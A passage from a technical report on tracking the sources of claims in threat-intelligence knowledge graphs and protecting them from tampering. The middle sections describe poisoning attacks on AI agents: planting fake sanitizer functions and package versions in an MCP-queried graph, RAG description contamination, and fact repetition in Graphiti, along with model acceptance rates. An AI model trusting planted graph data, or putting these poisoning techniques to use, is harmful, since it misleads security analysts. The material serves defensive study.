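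The alternative also predates 2021. Mitra and colleagues cite work from 2005 that added a fourth part to each triple to record its source.

Even a precise record can be wrong if the extraction software makes a mistake. RelExt ignores the wording between two entities, so it could have produced "GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN" from the vendor's report as well, and the record would wrongly name the vendor as the source of that claim. This is another reason to store the sentence, since an analyst who reads it can see the mistake.

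### Attaching the source to the triple

Many knowledge graphs use RDF (Resource Description Framework), W3C's standard for storing triples. RDF has several ways to attach a source to a triple, and each can handle the GreyFinch example.

Reification, the oldest, creates a new item that stands for the claim and describes its parts:

```
:claim2  a                    rdf:Statement ;
         rdf:subject          :GreyFinch ;
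         rdf:predicate        :uses ;
         rdf:object           :AcmeVPN ;
         prov:wasDerivedFrom  :fakePost .
```

Reification takes five triples to record one source for one claim. They don't assert that GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN, so a team that accepts the claim must also add the ordinary triple. A query has to reassemble the parts before it can find the source. *RDF 1.2 Status Report* describes reification as unpopular, mainly because people consider it cumbersome.

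A named graph is a labelled collection of triples. If the pipeline puts everything from one report into one named graph, the label identifies the report:

```
GRAPH :fakePost { :GreyFinch :uses :AcmeVPN . }
```

Named graphs add a fourth field to each existing triple and require no extra triples. The database stores the publisher and date once per report. A query can return the label of any named graph that contains a given triple, and deleting a report means deleting its named graph. If the vendor later made the same claim, the triple would also appear in the vendor's named graph.

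This convention has to be documented, though, because RDF has no standard way to tell other users that the label identifies the source, according to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer*. The fourth field may also already be used for something else. The factory graph, for instance, uses five named graphs to separate its ontology, its provenance and other kinds of data. And one label per report doesn't identify the sentence behind a particular triple. The software company metaphacts describes a workaround in which each triple gets its own named graph.

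RDF-star, a more recent extension of RDF, allows one triple to contain another, so a source can be attached directly to a claim. However, its draft specification treats identical triples as the same triple wherever they occur. If a vendor made a claim in 2024 and a blog repeated it in 2026, the triple would have two sources and two dates, with no record of which date belongs to which source.

RDF 1.2, which grew out of that work, solves this with a reifier, a name for one particular occurrence of a claim:

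```
<< :GreyFinch :uses :AcmeVPN ~ :claim2 >>
    prov:wasDerivedFrom :fakePost .
```

This stands for two triples. One connects the name "claim2" to the claim, and the other connects "claim2" to its source. The vendor's claim would get a different name, with its own date and sentence. The notation records the claim without asserting it, while a slightly different notation records and asserts it. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) explicitly allows unasserted claims to contradict asserted ones.

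A security team could store everything it reads but assert only what it has accepted. Wikidata, the public knowledge graph connected to Wikipedia, has long worked in a similar way. Vitali and Pasqual describe how it stores each claim with its source and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated, and can add an ordinary triple for a claim it promotes to a fact.

RDF 1.2 is not yet a finished standard, and RDF 1.1 remains the latest full Recommendation. W3C published the core RDF 1.2 document on 7 April 2026 as a Candidate Recommendation, a stage at which it asks developers to try a specification out, and the *rdf-concepts cover page* still lists it that way. In July, according to minutes from W3C's *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026), members still had a long list of issues to settle before other parts of the standard could reach the same stage. One developer reported that unasserted triples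 need indexing, and that the solution had been to associate each one with its reifier. RDF4J, a widely used programming library, can read and write the new notation, but the database QLever was not ready, according to the July minutes.

In STIX, by contrast, a relationship is already a separate object with its own identifier, so the vendor and the fake blog could each have a "uses" object connecting the same malware and product. The documentation for MITRE ATT&CK's STIX data lists fields for the creator, outside references, the creator's confidence and whether the object has been revoked. The creator field is optional, and the source is undefined if creators leave it out to stay anonymous. When filled in, the field identifies whoever made the STIX object, so if a team's own pipeline converts a report, the original report belongs in the outside references.

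| Method | Extra storage for one source of one claim | Finding the source of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entity links (UCO 3.0) | None for the claim itself, but one link from each entity to each report | Ambiguous when several reports mention both entities |
| Reification | Five triples | Match the claim's parts, then its source |
| One named graph per report | One extra field | Match the triple and read the label |
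| RDF 1.2 | Two triples | Match the triple and read its source |
| STIX relationship object | One object with its own identifier and timestamps | Filter by relationship and both entities, then read the references |

For a graph of a million claims with one source each, reification would add five million triples and RDF 1.2 would add two million, not counting those for dates or source sentences. Using one named graph per report adds the least data of the precise options and works with existing databases. A team that wants to record the source sentence for every claim has a good reason to accept the extra triples of RDF 1.2, provided its database supports it. STIX is most useful for exchanging claims with other organisations.

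### Withdrawing a false claim

Once the team discovers that the blog post is fake, it has to remove the false triple and everything the graph inferred from it. Suppose the graph applies the rule that if a campaign uses some malware, and that malware uses a tool, then the campaign uses the tool. A vendor report and a government advisory both state that a campaign called Operation Lantern uses GreyFinch. The graph combines this with the false triple and infers that Operation Lantern uses AcmeVPN, which no report claimed.

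Database researchers handle such cases with a provenance polynomial, a formula that records which sources a fact depends on. Each source gets a letter, here *a* for the vendor report, *b* for the fake post and *c* for the advisory. Multiplying two terms means that a conclusion needs both, and adding them means that either is enough. Setting *b* to zero withdraws the post, and any fact whose formula then becomes zero has lost its support.

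| Fact | Formula | With *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN | *b* | 0 |
| GreyFinch uses PowerShell | *a* + *b* | *a* |
| Operation Lantern uses GreyFinch | *a* + *c* | *a* + *c* |
| Operation Lantern uses AcmeVPN (inferred) | (*a* + *c*) × *b* = *ab* + *bc* | 0 |
| Operation Lantern uses PowerShell (inferred) | (*a* + *c*) × (*a* + *b*) = *a*² + *ab* + *ac* + *bc* | *a*² + *ac* |

Both claims about AcmeVPN disappear. The conclusion about PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, remains, although the fake post also supported it. *a*² means that the vendor report supplies both facts the rule needs, and *ac* means that the advisory supplies one and the vendor report supplies the other. If the team had withdrawn the vendor report instead, only *bc* would have remained, and the conclusion would have depended partly on the fake post.

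These formulas grow quickly if the software multiplies them out. If a conclusion takes five steps, each with ten possible sources, its expanded formula has 100,000 terms. The unexpanded formula needs only the fifty original entries, so it makes sense to store that version. Another option is to delete all inferences after a withdrawal and run the rules again.

The letters can also stand for individual claims. This helps because a convincing fake contains many true statements, and a team may want to keep those it has confirmed elsewhere. It also helps if an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's website for a week. The team would withdraw what the crawler collected that week and keep the years of good reports before it. It would need the crawler's own timestamps, because the attacker could have backdated the posts.

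Merging is one of two steps in the pipeline that need extra care. If the software merged two malware names because the fake post listed them as aliases, every conclusion that relies on the merge also depends on the post. The merge therefore needs its own source record and a place in the formula, and the team must be able to undo it.

The formulas also don't cover rules that discard facts, only rules that add them. If a false update said that Stuxnet had switched to process hollowing, a pipeline that keeps only the latest value would delete "Stuxnet uses DLL injection". Setting the update's letter to zero would then remove the false value without restoring the true one. A graph that may receive false updates should keep old claims and mark them as superseded.

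TRACE-CTI works on this principle. When someone revokes a source, an extraction setup or an earlier approval, the system marks it inactive, recalculates the support for every affected claim, and removes from the trusted view any claims that no longer meet the team's policy. It keeps the old versions, so an analyst can still find out why the team believed something last month.

Valletta and colleagues checked that every claim kept a complete path to its source as they added six extraction setups in turn. They never ran a revocation, and the trusted part of their graph only grew, from 2,850 claims to 20,209. The revocation design is sound in principle, but they did not measure how long it takes on a large graph or how often it removes the wrong claims.

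Withdrawing a false triple inside the graph also doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Analysts may have used the triple to write detection rules or shared it with partners. A team can use STIX's "revoked" field to tell partners that it has withdrawn its own object. But an attacker who published a false object has no reason to revoke it, so each recipient has to keep its own list of false objects.

### Where the trail breaks

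Sources are hardest to track in summaries. When a language model summarises a region of the graph for GraphRAG's global search, it may condense forty descriptions from thirty reports into a few paragraphs without recording which report supplied which phrase. LightRAG's merged entity descriptions have a similar weakness. If one of the thirty reports turns out to be fake, deleting its triples leaves its claim in the summary.

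The safe approach is to treat a summary as dependent on every report used to write it, and to rewrite it whenever one of them is withdrawn. But these summaries take a lot of computation to build and refresh, as TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues note. Having the model cite a claim's identifier after each sentence would take less computation, because only the affected sentences would need rewriting. However, models can cite the wrong claim or blend several into one sentence, so someone would have to check the citations before using them to decide what to rewrite after a withdrawal.

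Many teams also have older graphs, or graphs bought from a supplier, with no source records. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out that a graph from a third party doesn't expose the source text or the extraction process. A team with an archive of old reports could search it for each triple. A match would show that a report contains the claim, but not that the graph got the claim from that report.

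The triples without a match need a label such as "source unknown", which counts as a separate source, *u*, in a formula. If a claim has the formula *b* + *u* and the team withdraws *b*, the claim remains because *u* still supports it, even though the unknown source may have been the same fake post. Claims that depend only on *u* probably deserve a review before anyone acts on them.

Copies cause the same trouble on a larger scale. In the earlier example, criminals announce an invented data breach on a forum and news sites repeat it. If the forum post is *f* and three articles repeat it, the claim's formula is *f* + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃, and withdrawing the post leaves three apparently independent sources. If the graph records that all three articles came from the post, it can replace each *n* with *f*. The formula becomes 4*f*, and withdrawing the post brings it to zero.

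UCO 3.0 can record that one source repeats another with its "wasDerivedFrom" relationship. This relationship is hard to fill in because articles often don't link to the post they repeat, and an attacker who runs several blogs will avoid linking them to each other.

A link can also suggest that a report derives from a page it only cites. One of the four pages from which the Dark Caracal report supposedly derives is called "T1093", which looks like an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Lookout presumably cited it to define a technique, not as evidence about Dark Caracal. If a graph treated every link as a derivation, withdrawing one catalogue page could remove the findings of every report that cited it for a definition.

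## Protecting source records and the graph from tampering

Mitra and colleagues' pipeline takes its source details from the report's own text, so a forger can supply them. To prove where a report came from, a team needs evidence that a forger can't produce by typing a name. It also has to protect that evidence and the triples from tampering by anyone who can write to the database.

### Checking where a document came from

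The crawler can collect the first piece of evidence itself by opening each page over HTTPS. The server then has to present a certificate for its domain name, and encryption stops anyone in between from altering the page. A team that keeps a list of each publisher's real domains can check the domain name against that list.

A secure connection proves which server sent a page, but not who wrote it. *ATHAFI*, a threat-hunting system with its own knowledge graph, took lists of suspicious files and addresses from AlienVault's Open Threat Exchange. According to *ATHAFI* (2020), anyone could post there. A team using such a site therefore needs to record the contributor's account as well as the site.

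HTTPS also protects a report only while it is in transit. One participant on a mailing list run by OASIS, the standards body behind STIX, wanted objects that recipients could still check after storing them and passing them on. A hash partly meets this need. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. A manifest lists approved documents with their hashes.

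He's question-answering system for building standards filtered what the language model read against a manifest of official files and their hashes. A passage earned one point if its file was on the manifest and another if the hash matched, and lost a point if the system couldn't trace it to the manifest. Official passages scored 2 and planted ones −1, which was too low to reach the model. Some planted claims reached it anyway, because LightRAG had already copied them into its descriptions of entities and relationships, which don't record sources. He concludes that the check has to happen before indexing, which in a security graph means before extraction.

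A manifest proves that a file is the one somebody approved, so it helps only if the approval was sound. Approving each file is manageable for building standards, which have a short list of official documents. But a threat-intelligence crawler finds new reports every day, and the newest are often the most useful. A workable compromise is to admit reports from listed publishers automatically and hold the rest for review. The manifest needs protection too, since an intruder could add a fake report and its matching hash. One recommendation is to sign the manifest and treat the right to add documents as a privileged role.

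### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a report by combining it with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact report. The signature stays with the report wherever it goes and, unlike a hash, identifies the signer.

A valid signature doesn't show that the signer is right. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, lists three things that authenticating a source leaves open: whether the source is honest, whether it is accurate, and whether it is independent of other sources. Independence is easy to forget. Someone who runs five blogs can create five keys in a minute, and a system that counts valid signatures will count them as five independent sources.

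The recipient also needs the right public key. A forger can sign a fake report with a new private key and enclose the matching public key, labeled "Lookout", and the signature will be valid. A 2022 message in OASIS's *STIX WG* thread therefore notes that recipients have to verify public keys through a separate channel.

Some software makers already sign their security advisories. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) Version 2.0* is a standard for publishing advisories in machine-readable form. A CSAF "trusted provider" must supply a hash and an OpenPGP signature, according to Greenbone's *Understanding CSAF 2.0 Stakeholders and Roles*. Huawei was due to speak at a December 2024 event about how it set itself up as a trusted provider, according to the event programme (OASIS, 2024). The term "trusted provider" refers to how a company publishes, so an advisory from one can still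 be wrong.

### Why signed threat reports are rare

Signing has been harder to establish for STIX, partly because STIX objects are normally written in JSON, a text format. Two programs can write the same object with its fields in a different order, which changes the bytes but not the meaning, so a signature made on one version fails on the other. A contributor to OASIS's *"Signature" of STIX Objects* thread called this a known issue, because no standard yet defined a single correct way to write JSON data. Keirstead, an architect at IBM, argued in 2018 that a signature should cover an object's content regardless of format.

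There is now a standard way to put JSON into one fixed form, and a draft signature scheme from ITU-T (2023), the United Nations' telecommunications standards body, uses it. The other obstacle is organisational. Another contributor to the OASIS thread, who had been raising the matter since 2015, wrote that there was no defined way to check who had signed an object and with what authority, and called this "one of the greatest limiting factors for STIX signatures".

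In January 2022, OASIS members set up a working group on signing. By March it had settled on a separate signature object that could cover a report and everything in it at once. However, none of the 18 STIX 2.1 object types that Arazzi and colleagues listed in 2023 was a signature.

The evidence that few publishers sign their reports is indirect, since it comes from the standard and the people who work on it rather than from a count of signed reports. Many threat reports are also ordinary web pages, which neither CSAF nor STIX covers. For most of what a team reads, the best available proof of source will probably be the domain name and the team's own saved copy.

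### An attack on a working graph

Someone who can write directly to the database can bypass all of these checks. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on a working knowledge graph with 42 million nodes, or entities. The graph records which software functions call each other and which packages depend on others. AI agents query it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. All users' tools shared one database connection without individual permissions, so anyone who could log in could also change the graph.

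One of their six scenarios concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. The agent first searched for a function that handles user requests, found nothing, and answered that it couldn't confirm that anything cleaned the input. The researchers then added three functions to the graph: one that receives a request, one that cleans it, and one that passes it to the database. The cleaning function didn't exist in the code, but the agent followed the chain and concluded that the risk of SQL injection appeared to be mitigated. In another scenario, it reported a fake version 99.0.1 of a package as the latest release.

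In both cases, the agent reasoned correctly from false data. A false triple planted in a security graph, such as a claim that a patch mitigates a vulnerability it doesn't fix, could mislead an analyst's assistant in the same way. Five of the six scenarios required 19 new nodes in total, which the researchers deleted afterwards. The sixth changed an existing node.

They then tested whether nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would accept the fake cleaning function, with 30 trials per model. Each model called a tool to look up whether SQL injection was mitigated and had to answer yes or no. The tool returned a prepared answer containing the fake functions, so these trials didn't use the 42-million-node graph. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269, including six in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats. Under stricter scoring, that model's acceptance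 rate was 80%. The rates were consistent when the tool queried a live poisoned database, and the fake package fooled the models in all 270 trials.

The wording of the question greatly affected the results. Three of the models were also asked an open-ended question about the function's security, again with 30 trials each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the fake in 3.3% of its answers, GPT-5-mini in 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2%. These results are less reassuring than they look, because the models mostly hedged instead of reaching a verdict, and hedging doesn't show that they noticed the forgery. Security teams also ask many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a flaw affects a product.

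When the models rejected false data, they did so because of how it looked. In 20 trials per model, none of three models accepted a function with a name like "hack_sanitize_v2". In 15% to 32% of trials, they accepted one with a sensible name but a clue such as the wrong file extension. They always accepted one whose name followed the graph's conventions and whose entry cited a well-known security standard. GPT-5.1 rejected the fake in all 30 trials when it arrived as pasted text, but accepted it in all 30 when it came through the tool. A team that tests its own assistant should therefore plant the false data in a copy of the graph and let the assistant find it.

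The developers have since replaced all nine models with newer ones, so the percentages may be out of date. The researchers also didn't test human analysts, who might believe the same entries.

### Restricting and recording changes

The simplest remedy is to give the AI's tool a read-only database account. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test this, but it hardly needs testing, because an account without write permission can't add a fake function, whichever model is using it. The extraction pipeline and administrators still need write access, however, and an attacker might take over the pipeline or an administrator's account. An assistant that remembers what users tell it, like the one in the ShadowMerge experiment, can't be read-only either. In most security graphs, though, the pipeline could be the only program with permission to add triples, and analysts could send their corrections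 to a queue for someone else to approve.

The team needs to log every change made by accounts that still have write access, with the time, session and account. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest looking for entries added by hand when imports normally arrive in batches, edits to security-related fields outside the usual process, and changes at odd hours, but they didn't test this. Logging also doesn't stop a false change, so the graph will keep returning the false answer until somebody reads the log.

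An intruder with enough access might edit the log as well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of defences, describes a way to make such edits visible by chaining the entries together:

h(t) = H( h(t−1) ‖ H(entry t) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each new value depends on the one before it, so changing entry 500 changes h(500) and every value after it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a tool for checking AI agents, instead arranges its records in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about twenty hashes with this tree, while a simple chain could require recomputing most of the log.

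Neither method helps if the intruder can recompute everything and replace the final value, so the team has to keep copies of that value somewhere the intruder can't reach. If the team sends a copy to a separate system every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed. Even then, an intact log proves only that nobody has altered the history, which may include false claims that the pipeline extracted.

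Keeping old versions of the graph lets agents compare its current state with an earlier one. When agents saw a snapshot from before the attack, which lacked the cleaning function, they recognised the function as new and flagged it as suspicious. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues don't give the number of trials for this test. The method failed when the attacker instead changed a real function's record from unreviewed to safe and "reviewed by the security team". Three models each saw both versions in 30 trials and accepted the change in 96.6% to 100% of valid trials.

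This is because a genuine repair would change the same fields in the same way, which is also what makes GRAGPoison's invented updates convincing. Even the success with new entries may not carry over to threat intelligence, because a security graph gains new malware and techniques all the time. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose checking whether a change in the graph has a matching change elsewhere, such as an edit to the source code, but leave the test to future work.

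### Making the model doubt the graph

The remaining tests tried to get the model itself to question what it had read.

| Test | Trials per model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still believes the graph when a code search contradicts it | 10 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Catches the fake when the prompt names it | 30 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Doubts false data after a general warning | 30 | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
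| Doubts genuine data after the same warning | 30 | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |

In the first test, the agents could also search the source code, and the search showed that the cleaning function didn't exist. Most either reported the contradiction or rejected the graph's claim. The samples are small, and GPT-5-mini's 25% is two answers out of eight, because two of its trials failed. Still, letting agents check the code makes the attack harder, because an attacker would also have to plant a file there, where other programmers would normally review it.

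The agent changed its conclusion only when the evidence explicitly contradicted it. In a follow-up to the SQL injection scenario, it searched the company's work records and found nothing about the cleaning function, but kept its conclusion because it reasoned that such records don't include every code change. This is a problem for threat intelligence, where it is more common for records not to mention a claim than to contradict it. An analyst can check source code to see whether a function exists, but no register lists the techniques that a piece of malware doesn't use.

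The prompt in the second row named the cleaning function and asked whether an attacker could have injected it. To write such a prompt, a defender must already know which entry to ask about. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also report no results for this prompt on genuine data, so it may make models doubt whatever it mentions. They did run that comparison for a general warning about unreliable data, and it made each model doubt true and false claims equally often, so the warning is useless for detecting false ones. Stern standing instructions to verify every tool response had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instructions and then accepted the false data.

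### From a signed report to a signed triple

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' most ambitious proposal, which they did not build or test, is to give every entity in the graph a signed hash. The hash would link the entity's current state to the import or edit that produced it. If an intruder changed a property, the signature would no longer match.

Markers of this kind would also address a gap that publishers' signatures leave open. A publisher signs the exact text of a report. The triple "GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN" is not part of that text, so the signature doesn't cover it, and the pipeline has to sign a record of its own. *MemLineage* (2026) describes such records for the memory of AI agents. Adapted to the GreyFinch example, one might look like this:

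```
content        GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN
writer         extraction pipeline
source hash    fingerprint of the saved report
parent entry   the sentence the triple came from
time           when the pipeline wrote the triple
signature      covers every field above
```

A valid signature here proves that the pipeline derived the triple from a particular file and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the extraction was correct. Only about half the triples in Hakim and Song's test matched the annotations, so a team could sign many incorrect triples.

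If an intruder deletes a triple and its record, the remaining signatures are still valid, and only the log or an old copy of the graph will show that something is missing. An intruder could also put back an outdated triple with its original signature. If the pipeline's private key is stored on the same server as the pipeline, anyone who takes over the server can sign anything.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* recommends signing embeddings in a similar way, along with the source's hash, the time and the author. This would stop an intruder from inserting unsigned embeddings. But the paper goes too far in presenting it as a means to "eliminate" the poisoning of retrieval databases, because a fabricated report that arrives through the normal pipeline also gets a valid signature.

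*Epistemic Guard* sets stricter limits on what can be signed. It separates statements into seven kinds, including those confirmed by a user, verified by a tool or inferred by a model. It provides no way to sign a model's free prose or untrusted text from a tool. Under a rule like this, a GraphRAG paragraph summarizing forty reports could not carry a signature that made it look like one publisher's finding.

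### When the trusted publisher is compromised

On Friday 12 November 2021, an intruder sent at least 100,000 emails from an FBI address, according to Silicon Republic. The emails falsely warned of a cyberattack and blamed it on Vinny Troia, a security researcher. ITPro's *FBI email server hacked to send fake cyber attack alerts* reported that the headers looked legitimate because the intruder had exploited a misconfigured portal that the FBI uses to contact other law enforcement agencies. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes a report that members of a hacking forum had a long-standing feud with Troia.

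A pipeline that read these emails could have attributed the attack to Troia and recorded the FBI as the source. The source record would have been correct, and checking the sender's address would only have confirmed it.

Whether signatures would have helped depends on where the FBI kept its key. If the portal had signed outgoing messages automatically, all the fakes would have carried valid signatures. A publisher gets more protection by having a person check each message before it is signed on a separate machine, but this delays urgent warnings.

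The receiving team faces a similar choice about whether to hold new claims. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the FBI acknowledged the fakes on the Saturday, so a two-day hold would have kept this claim out. It would also have delayed every genuine warning by two days, and an intruder who takes over a little-read research blog may go unnoticed for much longer. A delay makes most sense for claims that nobody needs within hours. The address of a server that is attacking customers now has to go out quickly, but the name of the suspected attacker can usually wait until someone has phoned the publisher.

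## Scoring how far a source can be trusted

A source trust score is a number for how far to believe a document, an author or a publisher. A verified source record can confirm that a report came from Lookout and not from someone using its name, but doesn't establish how reliable Lookout or an unknown blogger is. Because the score applies to everything in a report, it can't identify a single false triple in an otherwise accurate report.

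A team can base a source's trust score on analysts' opinions, its past behaviour, its agreement with other sources, or support from other documents. Attackers can influence all of these, some with very little effort.

### Grades from analysts

The oldest method is to have people grade sources. In the Admiralty code, a NATO system, they give each item a letter for its source and a number for its information. SANS, a security training organisation, explains how threat-intelligence teams can use the code.

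| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Analysts must judge the source and the claim separately, according to a copy of the rules that the researcher Valentina Dragos submitted to a working group. A reliable publisher can therefore get a 5 for a claim that contradicts earlier reporting. A new claim that analysts can't compare with anything gets a 6, which means it has no credibility grade, not that it is less credible than a 5. The false warning sent from the FBI's address might have been rated A6, for an excellent source and an unchecked claim.

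STIX has one optional confidence field, from 0 to 100. In the proposal that OASIS members discussed for version 2.1, the number is the producer's confidence in its own data, so an attacker who publishes a fake object can set it to 100. The proposal also included tables for converting the number to other scales. One participant in an OASIS discussion worried that one program would store "high" as 100 and another would display it as an Admiralty 1, "confirmed by other sources", when no other source had confirmed anything.

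Converting between scales also distorts confidence scores. *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO*, EclecticIQ's documentation for its commercial intelligence platform, explains that the platform treats 30 to 69 as medium and 70 to 100 as high, then exports medium as 50 and high as 85. A one-point difference between two reports, scored 69 and 70, therefore becomes a 35-point difference on export.

The open-source platform OpenCTI keeps reliability separate from confidence. OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* describes reliability as a judgement of the source, usually a whole organisation, based on its technical abilities and history. But the security company dogesec shows that OpenCTI exports reliability in a custom field, which other software may not read.

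Grading by hand works for a few dozen regular publishers. It doesn't work for thousands of blogs, most of which would get an F6.

### Counting what a source has published

Mitra and colleagues calculate a provenance score automatically and store it in UCO 3.0. They count how often each author or organisation appears and convert the counts to weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each count and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The weight for document type is preset, at 0.7 for an after-action report and 0.3 for a blog. A report's score is the average weight of its source details.

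Their description is brief, but on a simple reading, two authors with counts of 3 and 1 would get these weights:

first author: e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

second author: e¹ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.12

If the second author publishes four more posts, the counts become 3 and 5 and the weights swap, even though nobody has checked whether any of the posts are true. The score rises with the number of posts, and a language model can write many in minutes.

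The presets don't prevent this. Suppose a report's score averages the weights of its author, publisher and type. A blog post by the busier author on the busier site gets (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.69. An after-action report by the quieter author and publisher gets (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.31. An attacker could also write the fake in the style of an after-action report and hope the extraction software labels it as one.

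Softmax makes the problem worse because it depends on the difference between counts, not their ratio. With counts of 30 and 20, the second author's weight is 0.00005, although 20 reports is a respectable record. Mitra and colleagues fairly describe the score as the amount of knowledge the graph holds about an entity, but that amount isn't a reason to believe the entity.

Counting has also caused errors in Graphiti, a graph memory for AI agents that can rank facts by how often people have mentioned them. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, had one user resubmit a few of another user's facts. The attacker added no false statements, but the repetition changed which facts the agent read, and 70% of its 66 previously correct answers became wrong.

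### Learning from past behaviour

A better score would depend on how a source has behaved, not only on how much it has written. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, tried this on security posts from Reddit. Graduate students specialising in security, three to a post, labelled posts as credible or not. They agreed well enough on 1,206 posts and labelled 953 of them credible.

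The classifier used information about the account and the post, including the account's age, its karma (points from other users' votes), and a reputation rating for any website the post linked to. It also used an embedding of the security terms in the post, which shows whether the post resembles the credible examples or the others.

The combination classified 71.5% of a balanced set of 506 posts correctly. It accepted 67 of the 255 non-credible posts and rejected 77 of the 251 credible ones. Its false-hold rate (the share of true or credible material that a defence wrongly delays or rejects) was therefore 31%. At these rates, filtering all 1,206 labelled posts would raise the credible share from 79% to 91% but discard about 292 of the 953 credible posts.

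Past behaviour contributed little. With only the account and post features, the classifier was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the embedding, it was right 67% of the time, but the embedding depends on vocabulary, which an attacker can copy. One post containing "this exploit just works !!!" scored 0.791 out of 1. The students also labelled ordinary Reddit posts rather than deliberate fakes, so the test measures how well the classifier reproduces their impressions of credibility, not how well it resists an attack.

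An attacker could adapt to these features. Posts with links tended to be credible, as did older posts and posts from active accounts, but anyone can link to Reuters or wait a few months before posting a lie. An attacker could also avoid the wait by taking over an existing account. Khurana and colleagues mention the hijacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, which would have had an excellent score on any measure based on the agency's past. The hijacked account falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama, and the Dow Jones index fell 145 points in two minutes.

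### Agreement among sources

Truth discovery estimates the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims together, without human labels. It starts with a guess at how accurate each source is and treats claims made by accurate sources as probably true. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy from how many of its claims seem to be true, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

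Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, developed a version of this at Google. In the simpler model they started from, each question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A, and each false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. If the sources are independent, their probabilities multiply, which works out to giving each answer a weight:

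weight of an answer = product of n × A / (1 − A) over the sources that give it

An answer that nobody gives has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total turns it into a probability. A source's new accuracy is then the average probability of its claims.

Suppose two vendors name one country as the base of the group behind GreyFinch, and several fake blogs name another. There are eleven possible countries, so *n* is 10. The first round of the calculation gives these results:

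| Vendors' starting accuracy | Blogs' starting accuracy | Number of fake blogs | Probability of the blogs' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 97.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 3 | 6.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 4 | 72.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 6 | 50.5% |

If every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8, the default that Dong and colleagues used, three blogs easily outvote two vendors. If this were the only claim any of them had made, the next round would set the vendors' accuracy at about 2%, and later rounds would reinforce the error. If the vendors start at 0.99 instead, they outvote three blogs but not four. Lowering the starting accuracy for unknown sources raises the number of blogs the attacker needs.

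An attacker can also get a high accuracy score. A blog that copies 49 true claims from public reports and adds one false claim has an accuracy of about 0.98, even if the system correctly rejects the false claim. Its vote has a weight of 490, and three such blogs would outvote the two vendors by more than a hundred to one.

The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent, and copied reports are not. Dong and colleagues note that methods for detecting copying exist but hadn't been successfully applied to billions of web sources. A security team has far fewer sources to compare, though an attacker who paraphrases each copy will make the copying harder to detect.

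The assumption that each question has one true answer also fits threat intelligence badly. A group may have one home country, but a piece of malware can use twenty tools. "GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN" doesn't contradict "GreyFinch uses PowerShell", so honest sources that never mention AcmeVPN don't count as evidence against the false claim.

Dong and colleagues' main improvement addresses a different problem, that the extraction software may have misread the source. In their example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality read these pages and two others, and produce twelve votes for each answer. The improved model estimates the reliability of each program as well as each page, so it can attribute many of the Kenyan votes to two bad programs. In security graphs, about half the triples may not match the text,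 so without such a correction a careful vendor would lose trust because of errors in the team's own pipeline.

They applied the model to 2.8 billion triples from the web. Separating the two kinds of error reduced the squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Setting the starting accuracies from facts in Freebase, a public database, reduced it further to 0.054. Freebase also supplied most of the answers used for grading, so that comparison may overstate the improvement. It still supports the point of the GreyFinch table that the result depends heavily on which sources the system trusts at the start. Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, had earlier proposed a way to add a user's prior knowledge to any algorithm of this kind.

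### Support from other documents

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search rankings, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it, without comparing individual claims. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) adapted it to threat intelligence in *AuthRank*. They argue that checks on content can fail because new threats are hard to verify and attackers can imitate the style of genuine reports.

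Threat reports in a company's database rarely link to each other, so AuthRank infers the links. For each pair of documents with similar embeddings, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the earlier one. That rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one. The score of a document *d* is:

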